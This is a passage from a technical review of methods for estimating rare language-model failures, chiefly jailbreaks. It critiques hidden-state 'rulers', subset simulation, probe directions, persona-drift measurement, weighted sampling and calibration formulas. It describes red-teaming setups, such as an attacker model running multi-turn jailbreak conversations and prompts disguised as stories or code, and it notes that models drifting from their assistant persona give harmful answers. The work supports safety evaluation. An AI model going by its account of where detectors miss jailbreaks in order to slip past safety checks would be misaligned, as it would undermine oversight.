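| Mean difference | Both classes | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Centroid rotated 90° | Both classes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fisher's discriminant | Both classes | −8 | 8 | 24 |
| Logistic regression | Both classes | −8 | 8 | 24 |
| PC1, 50% failures | Only for the sign | −1 | 1 | 3 |
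| PC1, 1% failures | Only for the sign | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Failures only | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| One-class SVM, Gaussian kernel | Failures only | Low | High | Low |

Wang and colleagues tested thirteen rulers on handwritten digits: the mean difference, six rotations of it, and three versions of each distance-based ruler. For jailbreaks, they compared six families, dropping the one-class SVM and adding PC1, Fisher's discriminant and logistic regression. PC1 gave the most accurate probability estimates, and the mean difference was nearly as accurate.

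### From a jailbreak response to a score

For jailbreaks, Wang and colleagues had an attacking model hold 20-turn conversations with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct about each of 2,016 behaviours, 988 of them harmful and 1,028 benign. This produced 40,320 records. They then scored the responses in four steps:

1. They put the response text into the conversation template of the guard model, Llama-Guard-3-8B.
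2. They ran the guard model without changing its weights and averaged the hidden states of its last layer over all tokens, which gave 4,096 numbers.
3. A small neural network reduced these to 256 numbers and then to 64, and they rescaled the result to length 1.
4. They applied a ruler, such as PC1, to the 64 numbers.

The third step makes the score linear only in the reduced space, because a small neural network is usually nonlinear and rescaling every vector to the same length certainly is. The good results with PC1 are therefore weak evidence that a single direction in the guard model's own 4,096-dimensional space tracks closeness to a jailbreak.

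#### The ruler scores the guard model's hidden states

These scores use the guard model's hidden states, not the target model's. Wang and colleagues chose the guard model because its verdicts also define failure in their study. A response counts as a jailbreak if the guard model gives the token for "unsafe" a probability above 0.80. Using one model for both the labels and the hidden states removes any mismatch between them, but the scores and the labels are then likely to share mistakes. If the guard model fails to recognize a harmful response, the record counts as safe and will probably get a low score too.

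The score also describes only a finished response, so it can't measure how close the target model came to complying. Suppose a prompt gets a harmful response on 40% of attempts, but the model refuses on this one. The guard model processes only the refusal, which may look much like a refusal of a prompt that never succeeds. The score therefore doesn't estimate the chance that the same prompt would lead to failure next time.

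If failure means a guard model's "unsafe" probability is above 0.80, that probability can also serve as the score. It puts every failure above every non-failure and needs no fitting. Wang and colleagues argue that jailbreaks have no natural performance function, such as roof displacement for a building, but under this definition the probability is one. The six families they compared on jailbreaks don't include it. There may be a good reason to avoid it, since a guard model's probabilities can bunch near 0 and 1 and leave few responses in between. But without the comparison, we can't tell how much the hidden states add to the same model's output.

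Jiao and Anderson found safety information inside guard models that the outputs lacked, but this does not settle the question in favour of hidden states, because they used labels from outside the guard models. Wang and colleagues take their labels from the guard model's output, so a measure gets no credit for recognizing anything that the output misses.

#### PC1 still needs labels

Wang and colleagues point out that fitting PC1, unlike the mean difference, requires no jailbreak labels, but the rest of the method does need them. Choosing the sign takes a few labelled examples. Setting the threshold takes a labelled sample of known failures, because the threshold is a percentile of their scores. The calibration constant, which corrects for errors at the threshold, also requires labelled examples.

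The corpus also makes the task easier for PC1. About half of its behaviours are harmful, so jailbreaks are hundreds of times more common in it than in the traffic whose failure rate the method is meant to estimate. The two-dimensional example suggests that PC1 would do much worse if fitted directly on that traffic.

Wang and colleagues also don't explain how they trained the network that reduces 4,096 numbers to 64. They say in an appendix that Llama-Guard's "projection head" is trained for next-token classification, but the guard model's output layer produces a score for every token in its vocabulary, not 64 numbers.

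The reduction could have been trained with jailbreak labels. For handwritten digits, Wang and colleagues trained a contrastive encoder, a network that learns to place similar examples close together and dissimilar ones far apart. If they trained the reduction in a similar way with jailbreak labels, it would have separated the responses by label before PC1 was computed, and the largest variation would be the difference between jailbreaks and other responses. PC1 would then depend on the labels, even though computing it uses none. They report that 56 of the 64 dimensions contain almost no variation, which is consistent with a network trained for a narrow task but could also happen if the original hidden states were highly correlated.

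### Directions that separate harmful and harmless prompts

Earlier work mostly computed directions from the target model's hidden states for prompts. In *JailbreakLens*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) took harmful requests from a standard benchmark and used GPT-4 to write a harmless counterpart for each, such as asking how to protect personal information instead of how to steal it. They selected 400 samples and held out 30% for testing. They fitted three kinds of probe to the hidden state at the last token of each prompt: a linear classifier, one based on the difference between the class averages, and one based on principal components.

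On Llama-2-7b, the mean-difference direction, the principal-component direction and the linear classifier all classified close to 99% of the test prompts correctly from about the tenth layer onwards. The linear classifier was slightly more accurate than the other two, but its direction was harder to interpret. He and colleagues compared each direction to the model's vocabulary to find the words that matched it best. The mean-difference and principal-component directions gave words like "Sure" and "certain" at the safe end and words like "cannot" at the harmful end, while the linear classifier's direction gave mostly unrelated fragments.

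The sign of a direction needs care because a score that increases with recognized harmfulness can decrease as a prompt gets closer to a successful jailbreak. A safety-trained model will probably refuse a prompt that scores as harmful. Harmful requests that score as safe are more worrying because the model may comply with them. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) uses such a direction, built from harmful and benign prompts at a fixed middle layer, to follow a model as it writes its response, with the hypothesis that higher scores go with less compliance.

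He and colleagues applied their probes to prompts from seven jailbreak methods. Prompts from three methods that hide the request inside a story, a rewriting task or code scored as safe at every layer of Llama-2-7b. PAIR prompts scored as safe in the early layers but harmful by the last ones. Some jailbreaks succeeded after the model had first refused, and the probes scored their prompts as less safe than the prompts' effect on other parts of the model would suggest. A score taken at the end of the prompt can miss a failure that develops during the response.

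Across five models, the probe's probability that a jailbreak prompt was safe had a correlation of 0.64 to 0.79 with changes in a few attention heads that He and colleagues had linked to refusing and agreeing. That is fairly strong, but both quantities come from inside the model, so the correlation doesn't measure how well the probe predicts whether a jailbreak will succeed.

Qian and colleagues reached a different conclusion about where jailbreaks lie. They plotted the last-layer hidden states of Llama-2-7B-chat along the first two principal components and found that prompts from six jailbreak methods were closer to harmful requests than to harmless ones. Two of those methods are among the three that looked safe at every layer in He and colleagues' tests. One likely reason is that Qian and colleagues included the jailbreaks when they computed the components, while He and colleagues fitted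 their probes only to ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. Adding a new group of texts can change which directions are the top components, as in the two-dimensional example. Qian and colleagues used these plots only to motivate their filter, which gets its scores from the trained classifier.

### Directions for other kinds of failure

The same methods can produce directions for properties other than harmfulness. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how far a model has moved from its usual persona as a helpful assistant. They instructed three models to play 275 roles, including a consultant, a ghost and a pirate, and had them answer the same 240 questions in each role. They averaged the hidden states over all the response tokens for a role, then applied principal-component analysis to the averages.

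Every role answered the same questions, so averaging each role's responses before computing PC1 removed much of the variation in content and left the differences between roles. Without averaging, PC1 might well have picked up differences in content and wording instead. On ordinary chat responses, the components Lu and colleagues found accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in hidden states, and they think the rest reflects content and wording.

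In all three models, PC1 ran from fantastical characters at one end to roles like evaluator and consultant at the other, with the default assistant near the edge of the second group. Lu and colleagues also computed the mean difference between the default assistant and the average role. At the middle layer, its cosine similarity with PC1 was above 0.71 in every model, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. That is very high for vectors with thousands of coordinates, but still allows an angle of almost 45°. They recommend using the mean difference for other models, because PC1 might not correspond to the same property in those models.

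To test whether position on this axis predicts harmful behaviour, researchers started conversations with 2,750 combinations of a role and an unrelated question, then followed each one with 440 harmful questions. The model's position in its first answer correlated with the share of harmful answers in the next turn (r = 0.39 to 0.52). Position therefore accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation in that share (the square of the correlation).

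Models near the assistant end of the axis very rarely gave harmful answers, but models far from it could be harmless or harmful depending on the role. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon gave more harmful answers. Distance from the assistant is therefore better as a sign that a model could give harmful answers than as a measure of how likely it is to give them.

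Unlike most of the other studies, this one also tested whether the direction affects behaviour. Preventing the hidden states from moving too far from the assistant end reduced harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, without lowering performance on capability tests. This result makes it less likely that the direction merely correlates with harmfulness in the study's data, but it doesn't make the score a more precise predictor.

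Jiao and Anderson found that even two kinds of unsafe agent behaviour can need different directions. They computed one mean difference for unsafe tool use and another for openly harmful content. In two general-purpose models, the cosine similarity between them was close to zero at most layers. Unreliable directions don't explain this, since directions computed from separate halves of the same data had similarities as high as 0.81 in one model and 0.87 in the other. In all three guard models, each direction was also worse at ranking pairs of the other kind.

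Averaging all failures together gives a direction that reflects whichever kind is most common in the corpus. Fitting the weights to labels gives more control. For their detector, Jiao and Anderson used logistic regression and weighted the training examples so that the safe and unsafe records from each of six benchmarks counted equally. This linear probe on a general-purpose model had an average F1 score of 80.7% across the benchmarks, compared with 62.3% for the best existing guard model they tested. The probe had the advantage of training on examples from the same benchmarks.

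## From scores to the probability of a rare failure

A score helps researchers estimate how often rare failures occur by letting them break one rare event into a chain of common ones. Au and Beck (2001) developed this idea for engineering structures in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation*. *Bayesian subset simulation* (2016) traces it to multilevel splitting, an older technique for processes that evolve randomly over time. Wang and colleagues use subset simulation with a ruler as the score. The method also needs a distribution of inputs and a way to generate new inputs that score highly, both of which are harder to supply for language than for buildings.

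### Subset simulation

Zuev explains the idea with coin flips. A run of 20 heads has a probability of about one in a million, so estimating it directly to within 10% would take about 100 million attempts. But a run of 20 heads has to begin with a run of 19, which has to begin with a run of 18, and so on. At each step, the chance of another head is one half, which can be estimated with a few hundred flips. Multiplying the 20 chances together gives the probability of the whole run.

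In general, subset simulation surrounds the failure event F with larger and larger events, each containing the one before it. If F₁ is the largest and F_m is the failure itself, then

P(F) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F_m | F_{m−1})

With a score, each event is "the score exceeds some threshold", and the thresholds rise towards the one that marks failure, γ_F. Nobody knows in advance where to put the intermediate thresholds, so the algorithm chooses them as it runs:

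1. Draw N inputs at random and score them.
2. Set the next threshold at the 90th percentile of the scores, so that 10% of the inputs survive.
3. From the survivors, generate a new population of N inputs that all score above that threshold.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the 90th percentile reaches γ_F, then count the share of the current population that scores above γ_F.

The estimate is 0.1 for every completed level, multiplied by the final share. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that failure means a score above 4.2. The true failure probability is then 1.33 × 10⁻⁵. With no sampling error, the algorithm would proceed as follows:

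| Population | Scores in this population | Next threshold | Share above it | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | All | 1.28 | 10% | 10⁻¹ |
| 2 | Above 1.28 | 2.33 | 10% | 10⁻² |
| 3 | Above 2.33 | 3.09 | 10% | 10⁻³ |
| 4 | Above 3.09 | 3.72 | 10% | 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | Above 3.72 | 4.2 (failure) | 13.3% | 1.33 × 10⁻⁵ |

With N = 20,000, the five populations contain 100,000 inputs. If the inputs in each population were independent, the estimate would have a relative error of about 5%. Plain sampling would need about 35 million inputs to reach the same error. With 100,000 inputs, it would find one or two failures.

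Step 3 is the difficult one because, by the fifth population, the algorithm needs 20,000 inputs above a threshold that only one random input in 10,000 exceeds. Subset simulation gets them by starting from the survivors and moving each one in small random steps, a procedure called Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). Drawing inputs at random and discarding those below the threshold would take as much computation as plain sampling.

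Each step proposes a slightly different input. The algorithm rejects any move that takes the score below the current threshold. Otherwise, it always accepts a move to an input that is more common under the original distribution, and it accepts a move to a rarer input with a probability equal to the rarer input's frequency divided by the current input's. If the input in the example is the number being scored, a proposed move from 3.8 to 3.9 succeeds 68% of the time, because 3.9 is 68% as common as 3.8. A move from 3.8 to 3.6 always fails in the fifth population, because 3.6 is below the threshold. After enough steps, the population follows the original distribution restricted to scores above the threshold, as the conditional probabilities require.

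The steps may not move inputs far enough from where they started. If they don't, the 20,000 inputs are near-copies of 2,000 survivors, and the true error is larger than 5%.

A misleading score can do more damage. Suppose that at ordinary wind strengths a roof moves most in west winds, but it collapses only in a rare, strong north wind. West winds will fill the first few populations, and if no strong north wind happens to survive, the algorithm never finds the collapse. OpenTURNS's *Subset sampling method*, a documentation page for a statistical software library, warns of counterexamples in which subset simulation does not converge to the true failure probability, and recommends using knowledge of the physical system to avoid such errors.

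### A ruler in place of a performance function

Wang and colleagues replace the hand-designed performance function g(x), such as roof displacement under load x, with G(f(x)). Here f is the network that produces the hidden state, and G measures how close that state is to failure. The percentile rule, the resampling and the multiplication stay the same.

The product of conditional probabilities converges to the probability that the score exceeds γ_F. For the roof, that is the failure probability by definition. For a ruler, the estimate includes harmless inputs with high scores and misses true failures with low scores. Wang and colleagues state that the last event, a score above γ_F, has to coincide with the true failure. They rely on this directly for handwritten digits. For jailbreaks, they instead estimate the probability of a surrogate event and multiply it by a correction factor from labelled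 data.

A larger population does not correct the bias from a poor distance measure. When Wang and colleagues used the Mahalanobis distance on jailbreaks, they varied the population size N from 20,000 to 500,000. The random scatter shrank as expected, but the estimates stayed centred at about 0.7 times the reference value.

### The test on handwritten digits

Wang and colleagues took their digits from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten images. They added random perturbations to an image and estimated how often the classifier's prediction changed. To get a reference value, they ran the classifier on a million perturbations of each image and counted the changed predictions.

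They screened 13 rulers on 50 images whose predictions were known to change under perturbation, then tested the best five on 100 other images. Most of the best rulers measured closeness to known failures, and rulers that measured only distance from normal images did worse. The baseline was traditional subset simulation with settings from SAFARI, an earlier tool for testing how robust explanations of a model's outputs are. The table gives the most and least accurate of the five.

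| Method | Mean estimated failure rate | Mean absolute error | Queries per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centroid rotated 90° | 4.025 × 10⁻³ | 1.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 667,040 |
| Mahalanobis distance from failures | 4.029 × 10⁻³ | 1.48 × 10⁻⁵ | 714,960 |
| Traditional subset simulation | 9.636 × 10⁻³ | 5.72 × 10⁻³ | 447,160 |
| Plain sampling (the reference) | 4.026 × 10⁻³ | – | 1,000,000 |

The rulers' errors were about 400 to 500 times smaller than the baseline's, and their mean estimates were within 0.3% of the reference. These results show that a ruler built from labelled examples can replace a performance function when the hidden states separate failures well. They are much weaker evidence that the method can measure rare failures with few resources.

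The failures in this test were not very rare. In *Rare Event Simulation*, Beck and Zuev (2015) suggest a probability on the order of 10⁻³ or less as a guide to what counts as rare, and the average here was 4 × 10⁻³. At that rate, plain sampling reaches a relative error of 10% with about 25,000 queries. The rulers used around 700,000, about two thirds as many as the reference. The screening also relied on reference values for 50 images, which took 50 million perturbations, although researchers could spread that computation over many later estimates.

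The baseline was also easy to beat. Its average estimate was 2.4 times the reference, and it had 70 false positives over the 100 images, compared with 20 to 37 for the rulers. Wang and colleagues attribute both problems to a threshold that was too loose. Plain sampling with 667,040 queries per image would have had a mean absolute error of at most 8 × 10⁻⁵, 70 times smaller than the baseline's. So most of the 400-fold gap comes from the baseline's threshold, and a fairer test would have used a threshold chosen as carefully as the rulers.

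The reference has sampling error too. For an image that fails at the average rate, a million perturbations give a standard error of about 6 × 10⁻⁵, so even a perfect estimate would usually differ from the reference by more than the best ruler's reported error of 1.14 × 10⁻⁵. The reported average could still be that low if most of the 100 images never failed and so contributed almost no error. The estimates and the reference may also share data, since the same million perturbations generated the experiment's dataset. In either case, the differences among the five rulers are too small to establish which is best.

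### What the algorithm samples in the jailbreak experiment

Subset simulation moves inputs in small steps and checks how common each new input is. Both are easy for perturbed images, because slightly changing a perturbation gives another perturbation with a known probability. Text doesn't have small steps of this kind, and nobody has a formula for how common a given prompt is among users.

Wang and colleagues avoid both problems by sampling hidden states instead of texts. In their test on a second kind of attack, they call the population a "constructed latent fleet". They fix its jailbreak rate in advance at the adversarial fraction η times the jailbreak rate among the attacks. They don't specify how the algorithm moves a hidden state during resampling or how to turn a moved one back into a text.

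If the algorithm moves hidden states freely, some of its samples probably don't correspond to any response a model would write. Copying only stored hidden states ensures that every sample corresponds to a real response, but the later populations then contain nothing new. The main corpus has 2,016 responses for each turn of the attack conversations, so a population of 50,000 would include each one about 25 times on average.

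The running time confirms that the algorithm doesn't query the language model while it runs. Wang and colleagues report 289 milliseconds for their main ruler, which is far too short to generate and judge thousands of responses. They had already generated all 40,320 responses before the estimation began. They could also get the answer without subset simulation, by counting the jailbreaks at each turn and multiplying the rate by η, which is how they computed the reference. The jailbreak experiment therefore tests whether a ruler and subset simulation can reproduce a known rate, not whether they can measure one too small for plain sampling.

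Subset simulation can be run on real prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) maps a short vector of random numbers to a sequence of points in the space where a helper language model represents its tokens. It replaces each point with the nearest token and sends the resulting prompt to the model being tested. Small changes to the vector produce new prompts, and the vector's probability is known exactly.

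Eshra and colleagues also don't need a separate measure of how close an input is to failure, because they study excessive length and repetition, which they can measure directly on the response. They tested ten open-weight models, along with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and report that as few as 200 queries were enough for an estimate. The drawback is that their prompts are strings of nearest tokens drawn from an artificial distribution, which are unlikely to resemble what users write. They therefore present their probabilities as a common basis for comparing models, not as estimates of how often failures occur in deployment.

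### A floor under the probability, but no ceiling

Wang and colleagues prove a guarantee for their estimates. Let p̂ᵢ be the estimated conditional probability at level i, and pᵢ the true one. After l levels, the estimate differs from the truth by the factor

M_l = (p̂₁/p₁) × (p̂₂/p₂) × … × (p̂_l/p_l)

The proof assumes that, given everything observed so far, p̂ᵢ is on average no larger than pᵢ. The expected value of M then starts at 1 and never rises from one level to the next, like the money of a gambler whose bets are fair or worse. A theorem known as Ville's inequality limits how lucky such a gambler can get: someone who starts with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. Applied to M, it means that with probability at least 1 − δ,

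estimate ≤ true probability / δ

at every level, even if a researcher decides when to stop by looking at the results.

Suppose the estimate is 10⁻⁴ and δ is 0.05. The inequality becomes 10⁻⁴ ≤ true probability / 0.05, so the true probability is at least 5 × 10⁻⁶. The guarantee sets no upper limit, so the true probability could be 10⁻³ or 10⁻¹. An algorithm that always returned zero would also satisfy the guarantee, because zero is never an overestimate.

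Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the reported probability is "a statistically valid upper bound", but their theorem puts an upper bound on the estimate, given the true probability. Somebody deciding whether to deploy a model needs an upper bound on the true probability, given the estimate. Plain sampling provides such a bound. If 100,000 random inputs produce no failures, the failure probability is below 3 × 10⁻⁵ with 95% confidence.

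Stopping early makes the guarantee even less useful for safety. Stopping after three levels gives an estimate of 10⁻³ for the probability that the score exceeds the third threshold. Many inputs above that threshold don't fail, so a lower bound on that probability implies nothing about the failure probability.

The assumption behind the proof also doesn't quite hold. At every level before the last, the estimate p̂ᵢ is fixed at 0.1, so the assumption requires the true share of inputs above the threshold to be at least 0.1. But the algorithm sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of a random sample, and even with independent samples, the true share above it is below 0.1 about half the time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that theory does not guarantee the direction of this error. They argue that their accurate final estimates show the assumption to hold in practice, but those estimates can't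 show that it holds at each level.

With 20,000 independent samples, though, the error would typically be only about 2% per level. This is much smaller than the factor of 20 that the guarantee allows at δ = 0.05, which Wang and colleagues describe as loose. Poor resampling could cause much larger errors. The guarantee also applies to the probability that the score exceeds its threshold, so if many high-scoring inputs are harmless, the true failure probability can be below the supposed lower bound.

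### Hidden states as a guide for sampling

In SCARCE, the measure of closeness to failure helps determine what counts as a failure. Liu and colleagues' weighted ensemble sampling uses hidden states only to guide the sampling, and the evaluator's score determines which responses failed. This method works on responses to one fixed prompt.

The algorithm begins with N empty responses, each with a weight of 1/N. The model extends each response by some number of tokens. The algorithm then sorts the unfinished responses into groups, copies or drops responses until every group has about the same number, and adjusts the weights so each group's total weight stays the same. After several rounds, the estimate is the combined weight of the finished responses that the evaluator marks as failures.

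For example, suppose 10 of 1,000 unfinished responses look promising, meaning likely to fail, and the other 990 don't. The two groups have total weights of 0.01 and 0.99. After resampling, each group has 500 responses, so each promising response has a weight of 0.01/500 = 0.00002 and each of the others has a weight of 0.99/500 = 0.00198. If five of the promising responses end in failure and none of the others do, the estimate is 5 × 0.00002 = 0.0001. There are 50 times as many promising responses as before resampling, and their smaller weights correct for this.

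Poor sorting can't bias the estimate, because resampling preserves each response's expected weight. Within a group of total weight W, the algorithm draws n copies, choosing each response with probability w/W, where w is the response's weight. A response therefore gets nw/W copies on average. Each copy has weight W/n, so their expected total is w, the response's original weight. Grouping responses with similar chances of failing makes the estimate less variable.

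Liu and colleagues tested this on a small model that writes children's stories, counting toxic stories as failures. For one story opening, more than a million plain samples gave a failure probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. Each run of the new method used 14,336 samples. In the efficiency column, a value of 2 means the method needs half as many samples as plain sampling for the same accuracy.

| How the algorithm sorted responses | Efficiency | Runs that returned zero |
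| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 0.18 | 91.2% |
| By the evaluator's score | 0.38 | 5.9% |
| By layer-4 hidden states, then by score | 2.16 | 2.9% |
| By final-token hidden states at layer 3, then by score | 1.01 | 8.8% |

Plain sampling with the same budget would give an estimate of zero about 84% of the time. Even poor sorting by the evaluator's score avoided most of those zeros, although it made the estimates more variable than plain sampling would. Using the hidden state from layer 4, averaged over all tokens, halved the number of samples needed, while using only the latest token at layer 3 saved almost nothing. These configurations were selected from a larger set, so the gain of 2.16 is probably somewhat higher than a configuration chosen in advance would achieve.

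An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any single run. For the best configuration, the standard deviation between runs was 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, larger than the probability being estimated. The reference value is also imprecise, because a million samples at this rate contain only about 13 failures.

Liu and colleagues then estimated how often Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fixed prompts, using 1,024 samples per run. For early sorting they used the final layer's average hidden state, which had worked fairly well on the stories. In the three categories of harm they highlight, the error was 14% to 26%, compared with 32% to 61% when they sorted by the evaluator's score alone. This is modest evidence about very rare jailbreaks, because the failure probabilities were between 0.25% and 3.8% and there were only five runs.

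Keeping the evaluator separate also lets researchers change the definition of failure afterwards and recalculate from the same weighted responses. On another story opening, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity score that counted as failure, which made failures almost seven times as common. Estimates from the versions guided by hidden states stayed within about 2% of the new reference probability. Two methods that had learned to generate the original kind of failure underestimated it by about 60%.

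A team using SCARCE could adopt part of this approach by using the ruler to set the intermediate levels and the judge to check every input in the last population. That would stop harmless inputs from counting as failures, but it would still miss failures with low scores, because subset simulation discards everything below each threshold. Weighted ensemble sampling instead keeps a few inputs from every group and gives them enough weight to represent the rest.

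### Sampling activations instead of texts

Other researchers have tried to estimate failure probabilities from hidden states without finding any input that causes the failure. Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, describe ARC's comparison of such methods on small language models, which has become the standard test. They draw each token of a prompt independently from a known distribution and ask how often a particular token has the highest output score, or logit, for the next position. The models have one, two or four layers. The reference values come from 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random samples.

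One of their methods, *quadratic logit decomposition* (QLD), takes n hidden states from just before the model computes its logits and rescales them so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It then splits each hidden state into a part a, along a direction that favours the target token, and a remainder b. Pairing every a with every b gives n² artificial hidden states, or 4.3 billion when n is 65,536. QLD estimates the target token's probability as the share of these that produce it.

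The pairing is valid only if a and b are independent. Rescaling makes them uncorrelated, but they can still be dependent. Suppose the target token needs both parts to be unusually large, and each part is that large in one text out of 1,000. If the parts are independent, the probability that both are that large is one in a million. If they tend to be large in the same texts, the true probability could be as high as one in 1,000, and if they are never large together, it is zero. Drawing more samples doesn't remove the error from assuming independence.

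Wu and Hilton found that QLD was less accurate than importance sampling, which searches for inputs that trigger the token and then corrects the estimate for the bias introduced by the search. They still think methods like QLD are worth developing, because importance sampling fails when the triggering inputs are too hard to find.

Parulekar and Liu applied multilevel splitting to the same problem, in a method called GA-AMLS. It works much like subset simulation, with hidden states as the inputs. The score is the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so the failure region is exactly where the score is above zero. This avoids a problem with rulers, which can give a high score where there is no true failure.

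Parulekar and Liu model the hidden states with a distribution fitted to real samples, so their estimate is the probability of failure under that distribution. It treats the rescaled coordinates as independent and gives each one heavier tails than a bell curve. Small errors in the tails matter a lot because the rare failures are there. In tuning experiments, replacing the heavy tails with bell curves typically made the loss about five times as large. The method can also reach hidden states that no text would produce.

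On the benchmark, QLD tended to overestimate the probability, especially for the rarest tokens. GA-AMLS was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token. Some of its worst underestimates were for prompts made of hexadecimal characters. Parulekar and Liu attribute these to the tails of the fitted distribution rather than to poor resampling.

Which method did better depended on how the comparison penalized errors. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, GA-AMLS did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted for much more, QLD did better because it rarely underestimated. The comparison is also uncertain for the rarest tokens because the reference is noisy. At a probability of 10⁻⁹, even 4.3 billion samples contain only about four successes.

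Parulekar and Liu conclude that their estimates are useful for diagnosis but can't be used to certify that a model is safe. They say researchers should check the estimates against real inputs. The same caution applies to SCARCE's jailbreak estimates, which also depend on a constructed distribution of hidden states.

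## Calibrating a ruler on a labelled corpus

Subset simulation with a ruler estimates how often inputs score above a threshold. To convert that estimate into a failure probability, researchers need to know how many high-scoring inputs fail and how many failures score low. They measure both on a labelled corpus, a set of examples that a judge model or people have sorted into failures and non-failures.

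### From high scores to failures

The *surrogate event*, an input scoring above the threshold, stands in for true failure. *Precision* and *recall* measure how well it does so. Precision is the share of inputs above the threshold that fail, and recall is the share of failures that score above the threshold.

By Bayes' rule, there are two ways to write the probability that an input both fails and scores above the threshold:

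P(surrogate) × precision = P(failure) × recall

Dividing both sides by recall gives

P(failure) = P(surrogate) × precision / recall

Wang and colleagues call the last factor, precision divided by recall, the *calibration constant*. They compute it once from labelled examples, then multiply each simulation's result by it.

Suppose a corpus has 2,000 responses, of which 200 are jailbreaks. If 60 responses score above the threshold and 50 of those are jailbreaks, precision is 50/60, recall is 50/200 and the constant, precision divided by recall, is 3.33. If 0.3% of new inputs then score above the threshold, the estimated failure probability is 1%.

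The 50 cancels out of this calculation, leaving a constant of 200/60, the number of failures in the corpus divided by the number of high scores. The constant would be the same if only 10 of the 60 high-scoring responses were jailbreaks, so it doesn't measure how well the ruler detects failures. Using it elsewhere assumes that failures are still 3.33 times as common as high scores.

### Choosing the threshold

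Wang and colleagues set the threshold at a percentile of the known failures' scores. At the 75th percentile, a quarter of the failures score above the threshold, so recall is 0.25. A lower threshold keeps more failures but also more harmless inputs.

They tried the 50th, 75th, 90th and 95th percentiles. For PC1, the 75th gave the most accurate estimates when one query in 1,000 came from an attacker. When one in 10,000 did, stricter thresholds let in fewer harmless inputs. However, the 95th percentile took 522 milliseconds instead of 289 and was only slightly more accurate. They kept the 75th and left adapting the percentile to the share of attackers to future work.

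A strict threshold also takes more labels to calibrate, because few of the labelled failures score above it. With n labelled failures and recall r, the relative standard error of the measured recall is √((1 − r)/(rn)).

| Threshold percentile | Recall | Relative error with 100 labelled failures | Labelled failures needed for 10% error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50th | 0.50 | 10% | 100 |
| 75th | 0.25 | 17% | 300 |
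| 90th | 0.10 | 30% | 900 |
| 95th | 0.05 | 44% | 1,900 |

Setting the threshold on the same 100 failures doesn't remove this error. Exactly 25 of them will score above the 75th percentile, but the share of all failures above that threshold could easily be 20% or 30%.

### Precision depends on how common failures are

Recall describes only the failures, so it needn't change when failures become rarer. Precision does change, because harmless inputs make up more of the high scores. If π is the failure rate, r is recall and b is the *benign leakage*, the share of harmless inputs that score above the threshold, then

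precision = rπ / (rπ + b(1 − π))

*A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the same formula for medical tests, where precision is called the positive predictive value.

For example, a ruler with a recall of 0.25 and a benign leakage of 0.001 has a constant of 3.86 when a researcher calibrates it on a corpus where 10% of cases fail. The table shows what happens if the researcher then uses that constant on populations where failures are rarer.

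| True failure rate | Share above the threshold | Precision | Correct constant | Estimate using 3.86 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2.59% | 0.965 | 3.86 | 10% |
| 1% | 0.349% | 0.716 | 2.87 | 1.35% |
| 0.1% | 0.125% | 0.200 | 0.80 | 0.48% |
| 0.01% | 0.102% | 0.024 | 0.098 | 0.40% |

In the last row, the estimate is about 40 times too high, although the ruler is no worse than before. If there were no failures, 0.1% of inputs would still score above the threshold and the estimate would be 0.39%. With the old constant, we therefore can't distinguish a failure rate of one in 10,000 from zero.

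### Leakage when almost every query is harmless

Wang and colleagues derive a formula for this bias in their setting, where a share η of all queries comes from attackers. P_h is the share of attack queries that score above the threshold, P_b is the same share for ordinary queries, and π is now the share of attacks that succeed. If ordinary queries never cause failures, the true failure rate over all queries is ηπ.

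A constant calibrated on attacks alone equals π/P_h, the failure rate among attacks divided by their rate of high scores. Over all queries, the share that scores above the threshold is ηP_h + (1 − η)P_b. Multiplying the two gives the estimate:

ηπ + (1 − η)π × P_b/P_h

The first term is the correct answer, so the second is the bias. Dividing it by ηπ gives the relative bias:

((1 − η)/η) × (P_b/P_h)

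At η = 10⁻³, the first factor is 999, so the estimate is twice the true value even if ordinary queries score above the threshold only a thousandth as often as attacks do. At η = 0.1, the first factor is 9, and the same ratio raises the estimate by less than 1%.

Wang and colleagues state that the constant is exact if precision and recall don't change between populations, and that this holds when harmless inputs score far below the threshold. Checking that harmless inputs score this low takes a lot of data. If 5% to 25% of attacks succeed, a quarter of the successful ones score above the threshold, and no failed attack does, then P_h is between 1.25% and 6.25%. Keeping the bias below 10% at η = 10⁻³ then requires that no more than about one to six ordinary queries in a million score above the threshold.

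The corpus contains 20,560 records from benign behaviours. Even if the records were independent and none scored above the threshold, the 95% upper confidence bound on the leakage would be about 150 in a million. The benign records also come from 20-turn attack conversations about harmless subjects, which may not resemble ordinary traffic.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of positive tests is a poor estimate of prevalence and gave a correction. With b for the false-positive rate, which is the benign leakage here, it is

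P(failure) = (P(surrogate) − b) / (r − b)

The numerator subtracts the high scores expected from harmless inputs. In the last row of the table above, (0.0010249 − 0.001)/(0.25 − 0.001) gives 0.0001, the correct failure rate.

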